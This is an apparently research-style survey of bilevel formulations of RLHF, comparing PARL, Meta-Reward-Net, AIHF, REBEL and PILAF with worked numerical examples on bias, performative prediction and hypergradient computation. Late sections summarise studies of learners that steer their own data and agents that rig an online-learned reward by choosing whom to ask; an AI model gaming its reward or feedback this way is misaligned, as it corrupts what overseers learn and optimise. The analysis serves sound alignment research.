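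In PARL's loss for human feedback, the function $\ell_\phi$ contains the reward parameters but not the policy, which affects the loss only through the pairs it produces. If the data were fixed, the policy parameters $\theta$ would disappear from the upper level, and the problem would split into fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. With pairwise cross-entropy at the upper level, the problem is therefore bilevel only because the data collected depend on the policy.

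Data that change with the policy also create an error that the standard setting does not have. No developer can train a policy to its optimum, so any practical method uses an approximate one. In the tuning example, an undertrained model gives the wrong error on the validation set, but the validation examples still come from the right distribution. In PARL, an undertrained policy also produces the wrong trajectories. Chakraborty and colleagues split the resulting gradient error into a part from sampling the wrong trajectories and a part from differentiating at the wrong policy. They bound the difference between the trajectory distributions of the approximate and optimal policies by the product of a constant, the trajectory length, and the distance between the two policies' parameters.

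PARL cites one earlier exception to the fixed-data setting. Lu (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, studied problems in which the data at each level depend on the decision at the other level:

$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D_x(y^*(x))}\big[f(x,y^*(x);Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D_y(x)}\big[\ell(x,y;Z)\big].$$

Lu distinguishes performatively stable points, which retraining leaves unchanged, from performatively optimal points, which are the leader's best choices after accounting for how its decision changes the data. The solution to PARL's problem is a performatively optimal reward model, while iterative RLHF is a search for a performatively stable one. In the length example, their values are 0.22 and 0.29, respectively.

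Lu proves that a unique stable point exists under two-level versions of the conditions in the previous section. The paper also bounds the distance between the stable and optimal points, and the bound shrinks to zero as the upper-level data become independent of the follower. But Lu's algorithms are designed to find the stable point, so they would not solve PARL's problem. The lower level also differs from reinforcement learning. The follower's data depend on the leader's decision, whereas the data for a policy in training also change whenever the policy's own behaviour changes.

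### Other ways to connect the two levels

If the comparisons are fixed, a preference-learning problem is bilevel only when something about the follower appears in the upper-level loss. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), do this with a Q-function, a network that estimates the future return from taking a given action in a given state. They predict a person's choice between two clips from the Q-values at the start of each clip, in place of the clips' summed rewards:

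$$P_\theta(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(Q_\theta(s^1_0,a^1_0)-Q_\theta(s^2_0,a^2_0)\big).$$

The lower level trains the Q-function on rewards from the current reward model. The upper level adjusts the reward parameters so that the resulting Q-function predicts the labels better. To connect the levels, the algorithm trains a copy of the Q-function for one gradient step, measures the copy's loss on the labelled comparisons, and differentiates that loss through the step with respect to the reward parameters. Because only one step separates the reward from the loss, standard software can compute the derivative automatically. The reward model also trains on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which Liu and colleagues consider necessary to keep it consistent with people's choices.

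This method assumes that a Q-value can substitute for a clip's return, but the two can differ considerably. The person judged a short clip by its actual actions, while the Q-function estimates the return that follows the first action under the current policy, including after the clip ends. The upper-level expectation is over a given set of labelled comparisons, so the gradient has no data-dependence term, even though the program keeps collecting new comparisons during training.

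Demonstrations offer another connection. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, call their formulation AIHF, for alignment with integrated human feedback. Its upper level adds two log-likelihoods, one for examples of good behaviour and one for comparisons:

$$\max_\phi\;w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(\tau_w,\tau_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\log\sigma\big(R_\phi(\tau_w)-R_\phi(\tau_l)\big)\big].$$

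$\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of demonstrations, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a dataset of comparisons in which people preferred $\tau_w$ to $\tau_l$. The policy $\pi_\phi$ is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward $R_\phi$, and $\log\pi_\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the demonstrated actions. The policy enters the objective only through the demonstrations, so the two levels separate if $w_1=0$. Li and colleagues note that the result is then ordinary reward modelling followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

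The demonstration part has a simple gradient. Up to a constant factor it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau')\big],$$

so training raises the reward of demonstrated behaviour and lowers the reward of whatever the policy currently does, until the two match on average. The algorithm does draw fresh samples from the policy for this, but nobody labels them. Both datasets stay fixed, and AIHF is a standard bilevel problem in the sense of the previous subsection.

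Li and colleagues argue that the joint loss handles unbalanced data better than training in stages. Suppose that demonstrators gave response A 700 times and response B 300 times, and that A was preferred in 9 of 10 comparisons. A policy trained first on the demonstrations gives A 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to the comparisons then multiplies the odds of A by 9 (with $\beta=1$), which raises A to 95% on the basis of only ten comparisons. If each demonstration and each comparison counts equally, the joint estimate is $709/1010$, or 70%.

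The joint loss assumes, however, that one reward function and one softmax rule describe both how people write responses and how they choose between them. If A had won 900 of 1,000 comparisons, the joint estimate would be 80%, still well below the 95% from training in stages. RLHF is useful largely because people can recognise better answers than they write, and if the comparisons reflect this, 95% may be closer to what the developer wants. Li and colleagues report that joint training scored higher than RLHF for language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the judge, and had better average results on standard benchmarks at 7 billion. The preference data were fixed, so these gains don't come from modelling data collection.

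Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, start from the same complaint as PARL, that fitting the reward ignores the policy that collects the data. Their remedy is a regulariser that they call agent preference, which is the learned return of the current policy $\pi_k$. With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons collected so far, the reward parameters solve

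$$\min_\phi\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\phi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_k}\big[R_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

The regulariser favours reward models that give the current policy a high return, and the stated aim is to keep the new reward close to the one on which that policy trained. (A later version of the paper prints the objective as a minimisation of the log-likelihood plus the return. Taken literally, that would lower both quantities, contrary to the explanation beside it.)

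A penalty argument shows how such a term can arise from a bilevel problem. Let $V(\phi,\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $R_\phi$, and let $V^*(\phi)$ be the best return any policy can get under that reward. The lower-level constraint holds exactly when the shortfall $V^*(\phi)-V(\phi,\pi)$ is zero, so one can add $\lambda$ times the shortfall to the loss as a penalty. Dropping $V^*(\phi)$, which is hard to compute, leaves the loss minus $\lambda V(\phi,\pi)$. If returns can't be negative, the result is a lower bound on the penalised loss.

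Dropping $V^*(\phi)$ changes the problem, though. If every reward rises by the same amount, the best return and the current policy's return rise equally, so the shortfall stays the same. The *REBEL* objective falls, however, because the return grows while the predicted choices between clips of equal length do not change. The objective therefore has no minimum unless the rewards are capped.

The regulariser also differs from PARL's data-dependence term. Its gradient is the average of $\nabla_\phi R_\phi$ over the current policy's trajectories, so it needs no derivative of the policy and takes little compute. But the gradient doesn't include the prediction loss. It raises the reward of whatever the policy now does, whether or not the reward model correctly predicts people's choices there. AIHF's demonstration gradient has the opposite sign on the same trajectories, and lowers their reward relative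 to the demonstrations. The paper's example is a robot whose designer wants it to reach a distant goal that it rarely finds. Moving the goal closer would make training easier, but the robot would learn to reach the wrong place, so the weight $\lambda$ has to balance ease of training against faithfulness to the designer's preference.

### Predicting choices or judging the policy

PARL's general form allows a quite different upper level. In place of a prediction loss, the leader maximises

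$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[U(\tau)\big]+Z(\phi),$$

where $U(\tau)$ is the leader's own score for a trajectory and $Z(\phi)$ is a regulariser or a direct cost of the parameters. In one of the examples of Chakraborty and colleagues, a designer chooses where to place a workbench. A robot arm learns to reach it, and the designer's utility is the negative of the energy that the arm uses. In another, a designer chooses the goal cell of a maze, pays for moving it away from the far corner, and benefits when the robot reaches it.

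When $U$ does not depend on $\phi$, the gradient has no fitting term. Apart from the derivative of $Z$, all of it comes from how the policy's behaviour changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\Big[U(\tau)\sum_h\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]+\nabla_\phi Z(\phi).$$

A method that treated the trajectories as fixed would get no information from $U$ about how to change the reward.

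The two kinds of upper level can favour very different reward models. The table compares three values of $w$ in the length example with $\beta=1$: the value that repeated refitting reaches, the value that minimises PARL's cross-entropy, and the value that a leader would choose if its utility were the true reward of the policy's responses.

| How $w$ is chosen | $w$ | Cross-entropy loss | Average true reward |
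|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refitting | 0.29 | 0.680 | 1.08 |
| Bilevel cross-entropy | 0.22 | 0.678 | 1.06 |
| Bilevel true reward | 1.01 | 0.794 | 1.15 |

The reward model that gives the best policy has a loss of 0.794, worse than the 0.693 from predicting one half for every pair. It overstates the value of length, which happens to help because a larger $w$ makes the policy avoid A, the worst response. The bilevel cross-entropy gives the best predictions and the worst policy of the three, though its results differ only slightly from those of repeated refitting. The example shows that a lower prediction loss can come with a worse policy, even when the loss accounts for data collection, but one example with such a crude reward model doesn't show what happens in general.

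A utility of the policy is a more direct objective than pairwise cross-entropy when the leader can compute it. For example, the leader can score any trajectory by its metered energy use or by how far a robot walks in simulation. Most uses of RLHF lack such a score, but pairwise cross-entropy needs only the comparisons.

The other formulations fall on both sides of this division. Liu and colleagues score predictions, although the predictions come from the Q-function. The demonstration term in AIHF evaluates the policy by its resemblance to the demonstrators, so it can't give a policy a higher score for doing better than they did. The regulariser in *REBEL* resembles a measure of policy quality because it is a return, but that return comes from the reward model being trained, so it provides no outside check on whether the policy is good.

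| Formulation | Upper level | Lower level | How the follower affects the upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, human feedback | Cross-entropy on labels | Plain return | Through the pairs it produces |
| PARL, general form | Utility of trajectories, plus a regulariser | Plain return | Through the trajectories it produces |
| Liu and colleagues | Cross-entropy on labels, predicted from Q-values | Q-function's training error, with an entropy bonus for the policy | Through Q-values on given clips |
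| Li and colleagues | Likelihood of demonstrations and comparisons | KL-penalised return | Through the probability of given demonstrations |
| *REBEL* | Cross-entropy on labels, minus the current policy's learned return | Plain return | Through the return term |

### What the policy maximises

The lower level determines how smoothly the policy responds to the reward, and therefore the size of the data-dependence term. We can compare options for the lower level using the two-response example, where the reward model scores A higher than B by 2 and the policy can give the responses any probabilities.

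| Lower level | How often the policy gives A | Change in that share per unit of reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain return | 100% | 0 |
| Return plus entropy, $\beta=1$ | 88% | 10.5 points |
| KL penalty, reference gives A 10%, $\beta=1$ | 45% | 24.8 points |

PARL's lower level maximizes return alone, with no added preference for randomness or for an existing policy, so the follower always chooses what the reward model scores highest. In this example, the optimal policy always gives A when the gap is positive and always gives B when it is negative. The data-dependence term is therefore zero whenever the gap is nonzero, and it is undefined at a gap of zero, where the policy jumps. PARL's assumptions exclude such cases by requiring a unique optimal policy and a return whose curvature with respect to the policy parameters stays away from zero. A softmax policy does not meet these conditions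 here, because it can get ever closer to always giving A but cannot reach it with finite parameters.

Shen and colleagues define a more general bilevel problem for reinforcement learning. The upper level can be any function of the leader's and the policy's parameters, and the leader can affect the environment's dynamics as well as its rewards. The lower level can subtract a regulariser, a strongly convex function of the action probabilities in each state. This is usually negative entropy, so subtracting it adds an entropy bonus. For a single decision, the optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the action's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the entropy. Small changes in reward therefore produce small changes in behaviour, and the optimal policy is unique even when actions have equal rewards.

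Even with an entropy bonus, return is a non-convex function of the policy in problems with many steps. Shen and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding methods that differentiate through the follower's optimum. The bonus also keeps some probability on actions that get low scores from the reward model. This is a minor problem for a robot choosing among a few movements, but it would be a serious one for a language model, because nearly all possible strings of text are nonsense.

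A KL penalty replaces the preference for randomness with a preference for a reference policy. (An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy chooses uniformly.) This suits language models, which start from a capable pretrained model. *REBEL* gives the lack of such a starting policy in robotics as the reason for designing a different regulariser. With a KL penalty, the closed form from the first section also gives the derivative that the data-dependence term needs:

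$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

In the length example this is the length of a response minus the average length, divided by $\beta$, which gives the values of 0.043 and 0.22 above. The matrix $d\theta^*/d\phi$ no longer appears. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real language models satisfy neither condition fully. Because of the factor $1/\beta$, small changes in reward can move the policy a long way when the penalty is weak. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so the data hardly depend on the reward and iterative RLHF ignores little.

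### Was PARL the first bilevel formulation?

PARL's claim to be the first bilevel formulation of RLHF is too broad. At NeurIPS 2022, the year before PARL's first version, Liu and colleagues described *Meta-Reward-Net* as the first use of bilevel optimisation in preference-based reinforcement learning, an older name for RLHF.

The 2023 version makes a narrower claim, that no earlier formulation combined policy optimisation at the lower level with an upper-level expectation over that policy's trajectories. This distinguishes PARL from *Meta-Reward-Net*, whose upper level takes the labelled clips as given, and from Lu's work, which has changing data but no policy optimisation. The claim is less consistent with research on Stackelberg games played over many steps. In Shen and colleagues' version, the leader maximises its own return while the follower plays its best response, so the leader's objective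 is already an expectation over trajectories that the follower helps to produce. PARL cites several papers on such games but criticises them for relying on special structure or lacking convergence guarantees.

PARL's distinctive step was to fit the reward model to human choices using a preference loss that accounts for how the reward affects which choices people face. Shen and colleagues, who regard PARL as concurrent with their own work, credit it with correcting the objective for reward learning in RLHF.

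## Does the bilevel objective recover the true reward?

The bilevel objective generally does not recover the true reward, even when the reward model can represent it exactly and comparisons are unlimited. At the true reward, the fitting term is zero because the predicted probabilities match people's choices. But the data-dependence term usually isn't zero there, so the bilevel optimum is a somewhat less accurate reward that leads to pairs with a lower loss.

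### Two responses with a true gap of 2

A small example, worked out here and not taken from the PARL paper, shows the size of the effect. A prompt has two responses, and the better one has a true reward 2 higher, so people choose it 88% of the time. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and $\beta=1$. If the learned gap is $d$, the KL-penalised policy gives the better response with probability $p=\sigma(d)$. People compare two independent samples from this policy. When the samples are identical, the label is a coin flip and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The expected loss is

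$$\mathcal{L}(d)=\big[1-2p(1-p)\big]\ln 2+2p(1-p)\big[\ln(1+e^{-d})+0.119\,d\big],$$

where 0.119 is the chance that a person picks the worse response.

| | True gap, $d=2$ | Bilevel optimum, $d\approx1.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy gives the better response | 88% | 75% |
| Share of pairs with two different responses | 21% | 38% |
| Loss on a pair of different responses | 0.365 | 0.421 |
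| Expected loss over all pairs | 0.624 | 0.590 |

The bilevel optimum predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does. Its overall loss is lower only because its policy produces fewer identical pairs, which have the highest loss. The policy is also worse by the developer's own standard, average true reward minus the KL penalty. It scores 1.37, compared with 1.43 for the policy trained on the true reward.

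Repeated refitting does not have this problem here. With the pairs held fixed, identical pairs only add a constant to the loss, so the first refit gives $d=2$ and later refits do not change it.

The error depends on the strength of the KL penalty.

| $\beta$ | Bilevel gap | Better response, bilevel | Better response, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.89 | 59% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 75% | 88% |
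| 0.5 | 0.65 | 79% | 98% |

The bilevel gap falls further below 2 as the penalty weakens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, a policy trained on the true reward gives the better response almost every time, but the share of better responses from the bilevel policy levels off at 82%.

With PARL's own lower level, which has no KL penalty, the two responses in every pair in this example would be identical. The loss would then be 0.693 for any nonzero reward gap, positive or negative, so minimizing it would not even establish which response is better.

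### Label noise in the objective

The constant in the loss formula of Pukdee and colleagues explains the error. It is the average entropy of people's choices, a measure of how evenly they split: 0.693 for a coin flip and 0.365 for an 88–12 split. In PARL the pairs depend on $\phi$, so this term is no longer constant and becomes a second quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\underbrace{\sum_{\{y,y'\}}q_\phi(y,y')\,H\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big]}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\{y,y'\}}q_\phi(y,y')\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\phi(y)-r_\phi(y'))\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

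In the two-response example, moving from the true reward to the bilevel optimum lowers label noise from 0.624 to 0.569 and raises prediction error from zero to 0.021.

Two samples from a language model are often about equally good, and people then split almost evenly over which is better. This happens more often as a policy improves, because more of its answers are good. The label-noise term therefore penalises a policy that reliably gives good answers and favours one that mixes good answers with clearly bad ones.

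In some problems, the bilevel objective has no bias. Suppose a response is a number $y$, the true reward is $\theta^*y$, the learned reward is $\theta y$ and the reference policy is a standard normal distribution. The KL-penalised policy is then a normal distribution with mean $\theta/\beta$ and the same variance. Changing $\theta$ shifts both sampled responses equally, so the difference between them keeps the same distribution. The label noise therefore stays the same, and the bilevel optimum is the true reward. The bias arises when changing the learned reward changes how hard the responses are to compare.

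If developers could subtract the label noise from the loss, the true reward would have the lowest possible loss, zero. They would need several people to judge each pair so they could estimate how evenly opinion splits. Even then, other rewards could have losses arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-response example, a huge gap between the learned rewards makes mixed pairs so rare that wrong predictions about them add almost nothing to the loss.

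### Discarding identical pairs

Discarding identical pairs and averaging over the rest fixes the two-response example. Only one kind of pair remains, so the policy can't change the mix of pairs, and the loss is lowest at $d=2$. But if a developer gives identical pairs a loss of zero and still counts them in the average, the loss approaches zero as the policy settles on a single response, even if it is the worse one.

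With three responses, discarding identical pairs is no longer enough. To show this, we keep the true rewards from the length example (A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1), $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, but let the reward model set each response's score independently. At the true reward, the loss is 0.365 for A against B, the easiest comparison, and 0.582 for each of the other two. The average loss over the policy's pairs is 0.529.

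This objective has no minimum. The loss falls towards 0.365 as the learned reward of C goes to minus infinity, because C then disappears from the data and only the easy comparison between A and B is left. C, the second-best response, ends up ranked last. The policy gives B 88% of the time and A, the worst response, 12%. Its average true reward rises from 1.58 to 1.76 because B replaces much of C. But the average reward minus the KL penalty, which the developer set out to maximise, falls from 1.31 to 1.03.

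Gradient descent may not go that far, because it can stop at a local minimum near the true rewards, where the loss is 0.512. At that minimum, B's reward exceeds A's by about 1.57 instead of 2, and C's by 1.45 instead of 1.

### When the reward model is misspecified

No fitting method can make a misspecified reward model recover the true reward, so it is more useful to compare the policies that different fits produce. The data-dependence term can help, for example, when the reward model overrates a certain kind of response and the policy learns to produce it. People's choices then contradict the model's predictions, so the loss on those pairs is high and the term steers the policy away from generating them. Repeated refitting corrects the predictions on such pairs as far as the model allows, but it does not account for the possibility of avoiding them.

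The loss doesn't distinguish bad predictions from near-ties, so the term steers away from both. In the length example, the reward model was misspecified, but the bilevel fit still gave a slightly worse policy than repeated refitting. Discarding identical pairs in that example leaves the bilevel value of $w$ at about 0.22.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary iterative RLHF ends at the wrong point. In their experiments with small networks, failure was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. Their formulation makes the policy the leader, so the result doesn't support PARL's objective, but it suggests that ignoring the interaction between the policy and the reward model does the most harm when the reward model is misspecified.

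### Stable and optimal points

In the terms of performative prediction, repeated refitting finds a stable point in the example and the bilevel objective an optimal one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define the stable point $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ and the optimal point $\theta_{\text{PO}}$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, whose use produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$:

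$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],\qquad \theta_{\text{PO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

In the two-response example the stable point is the true reward, $d=2$, while the optimal point is $d\approx1.08$.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one of their two mirror-image cases, the chance of heads is $0.7+0.2\,\theta$ and the forecast is $0.5+\theta$. The stable forecast is 75%, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, but heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The optimal forecast still has a slightly lower squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An optimal model can therefore make wrong predictions on the data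 it induces.

For a strongly convex loss, they prove that the distance between the two points is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. The discrepancies in the table for different values of $\beta$ follow this pattern and are smallest under the strongest KL penalty.

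The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) splits any improvement in the loss into learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving to data on which the loss is lower. For the move from $d=2$ to $d=1.08$, learning raises the loss on the old pairs from 0.624 to 0.636, so the whole improvement comes from steering, which lowers the loss to 0.590.

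Much of this literature treats the optimal point as the goal, which is reasonable for a forecaster judged only on its losses. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can have a loss arbitrarily far above the optimum, and can even maximise it. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a forecast of one half has the highest expected loss of any forecast, while forecasting 0 or 1 reduces the loss to 0.01. These results are a reason to prefer PARL's solution only if the developer's goal is a low prediction loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the loss function encodes the goal, and that a loss that measures accuracy does not measure whether the outcomes are good. The difference between accuracy and good outcomes matters in RLHF because the developer fits the reward model in order to train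 a good policy.

### The incentive to change the data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) described this problem before PARL appeared. Its example is a recommendation system that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that the clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change the audience hidden if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it, and revealed if the system would learn to exploit it.

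In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best predictions are both zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number eliminates the other's randomness at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this to reduce later loss. When the researchers added an outer loop that kept and copied the learners with the lowest loss, the learners often did exploit it, although the loss function was the same.

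Iterative RLHF and PARL differ in a similar way. They share a loss function, but PARL's hypergradient reveals the incentive to change the pairs, which is hidden in iterative RLHF. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners among copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own changes. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulated recommender.

They also stress that changing one's data isn't bad in itself. For example, a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts. The purpose of RLHF training is to change what the policy produces, so a developer can't object to the change itself, only to choosing a reward because it leads to easier labels.

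Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable. In a grid-world version where both parents would say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided between the two careers and pursued the banker reward, which gave a nominal value of 4.9 but a true value of −0.1. The correct behaviour would have had a true value of 0.9.

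They recommend a stronger property, that a learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment and not on what the agent does. PARL is a slightly different case, because its policy takes the reward as given and gains nothing by altering it, and people's answers to any particular pair stay the same. But the learned reward does depend on things unrelated to people's preferences. In the two-response example, the learned gap is 1.89, 1.08 or 0.65 depending on $\beta$, even though people's opinions are the same. Refitting a well-specified model on unlimited data gives 2 for each of these values of $\beta$.

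Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is for the agent to learn the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy. The counterpart in RLHF is to collect comparisons from a fixed policy, which eliminates the data-dependence term but brings back the problems of scarce and missing outputs.

### The reply from exploration

Ding and colleagues interpret the term more favourably. In their version for language models, the term raises the probability of pairs of responses for which the model assigns a high likelihood to people's choices. They say this happens when the two responses are "as diverse as possible", and that it makes exploration efficient.

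The two-response example partly supports this. The share of mixed pairs rises from 21% under the policy trained on the true reward to 38% under the bilevel policy, which would help when labels are limited. Among 1,000 sampled pairs, the first policy yields about 210 mixed pairs and the second about 378. Estimates of the true gap from these pairs would have standard errors of 0.21 and 0.16, respectively.

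But the diversity here is a difference in reward, not in content. If people are evenly split between two excellent answers that take different approaches, the data-dependence term makes that pair less likely. In the three-response example, the term keeps the best and worst responses and drops the one in between. Exploration usually means looking where the model is uncertain or wrong, as Christiano and colleagues did when they selected pairs for labelling. The data-dependence term instead favours pairs that the model already predicts well.

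Exploration is useful during training, while the developer still has something to learn. PARL's objective also assumes unlimited comparisons, so it contains no measure of what the developer doesn't know yet. The extra variety therefore stays in the final policy, which still gives the worse response a quarter of the time.

A developer can have the variety without the bias by choosing the sampling policy separately from the reward. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) do this in *PILAF*. They set out to fix a related problem. When both responses in a pair come from the current policy, the gradient of the reward-fitting loss doesn't point in the direction that most improves the policy's true objective. Their method mixes ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response comes from a version of the policy tilted further towards its learned reward and the other from a version tilted away from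 it. Assuming that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prove that, with suitable weights on the prompts, the gradient of the fitting loss then matches the gradient of the true objective up to a constant factor and a second-order error.

### Measuring the policy directly

The bias comes from using prediction loss at the upper level, so a different upper-level objective can avoid it. If the leader in the two-response example maximises the policy's average true reward minus the KL penalty, the best gap is exactly 2. Both the leader's and the follower's objectives must include the penalty, because a leader that maximised only average true reward would raise the gap without limit to cancel the penalty's effect on the policy.

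Several recent methods for reward design have an upper level of this kind. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that train the policy on a modified reward and adjust the modification according to the true task return. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper level uses the policy's score in validation environments. Neither approach is designed to recover the true reward, because an imperfectly trained policy may do better with a different one.

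Both need a measured score, which most uses of RLHF lack. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) uses an objective that the designer specifies for its reward-design problem, but its human-feedback problem still fits the reward to preferences over the trained policy's outputs, as PARL does. Developers could get a substitute score by having people compare each candidate policy's outputs with those of one fixed policy and counting the candidate's wins. However, a win rate isn't an average reward, and every candidate reward model would need its own trained policy and a new batch of labels.

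## How can the gradient be computed through the policy?

The hypergradient includes the effect of the reward on the trained policy, so an algorithm has to estimate how a small change in the reward would change the policy. Retraining the policy after a small change to each reward parameter could measure this effect, but a reward network can have more than 100,000 parameters. Implicit differentiation calculates the effect from second derivatives of the return. Penalty methods use only first derivatives, but they need two policies for each reward. If the lower level has an entropy bonus, the optimal policy has an explicit formula, and differentiating it requires only the first derivatives of the reward.

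We can check each method on the two-response example from the previous section. Suppose the learned gap $d$ equals the true gap of 2, $\beta=1$, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the log-odds of the better response, so it gives that response with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The exact hypergradient is about 0.052. It comes entirely from the data-dependence term, because the fitting term is zero at the true reward.

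### Implicit differentiation

Chakraborty and colleagues solve PARL's problem with an algorithm called A-PARL. Write $V(\phi,\theta)$ for the lower-level objective and $F(\phi,\theta)$ for the upper-level loss when the reward and the policy vary separately, so that $\mathcal{L}(\phi)=F(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))$. At the optimal policy, the gradient of the return is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))=0.$$

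This holds for every $\phi$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\phi$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\phi$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V+\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V.$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V$ describes how the return curves as the policy parameters change. The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V$ describes how a change in the reward alters the direction in which the policy would improve. In Stackelberg's market, firm 2's profit has a second derivative of −2 and a mixed derivative of −1, so the formula gives −1/2. This matches firm 2's response, which is to cut its output by half a unit for each extra unit firm 1 produces.

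The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\nabla_\phi F-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta F.$$

In the two-response example, the gradient of the lower-level objective is $p(1-p)(d-\beta\theta)$. At the optimum, the mixed derivative is 0.105 and the second derivative is −0.105, so $\theta^*$ rises by 1 for each unit of reward gap. The loss rises by 0.052 per unit of $\theta$, so the hypergradient is $1 \times 0.052 = 0.052$.

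For each reward model, A-PARL takes $K$ policy-gradient steps and evaluates the formula at the resulting policy, because it never has the exact optimal policy. It then takes one step on the reward parameters and starts again.

The result can be badly wrong if policy training stops too early. In the example, the correct value of $d\theta^*/d\phi$ is 1. At $\theta=1$, where the policy gives the better response 73% of the time, the formula gives 0.68. At $\theta=-1$, where it does so 27% of the time, the formula gives −2.6. This value is negative because the objective curves upward there instead of downward. The loss also falls there as $\theta$ rises, so the data-dependence term is still positive, but it is about 0.15, almost three times the correct value of 0.052.

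### What A-PARL assumes

The convergence proof relies on several conditions. The rewards are bounded, and the rewards, the policy and its derivatives change smoothly with their parameters. Each reward has a unique optimal policy parameter. The return satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which for some constant $\mu>0$ requires

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\big(V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))-V(\phi,\theta)\big).$$

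This rules out policies that are far from optimal but have a gradient close to zero. Finally, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are bounded away from zero, so its inverse exists and isn't too large.

These conditions are hard to meet. Chakraborty and colleagues say a unique optimum requires a tabular or softmax policy. But a softmax policy with a separate score for each action has no unique optimum, because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the policy unchanged. The objective's Hessian also has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Fixing one score at zero removes this ambiguity, as using the log-odds does in the two-response example.

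The example still violates the other conditions. The objective's second derivative passes through zero near $\theta=-0.76$. At $\theta=-8$, the policy almost never gives the better response and the objective is 2.1 below its optimum, but the gradient is only 0.003.

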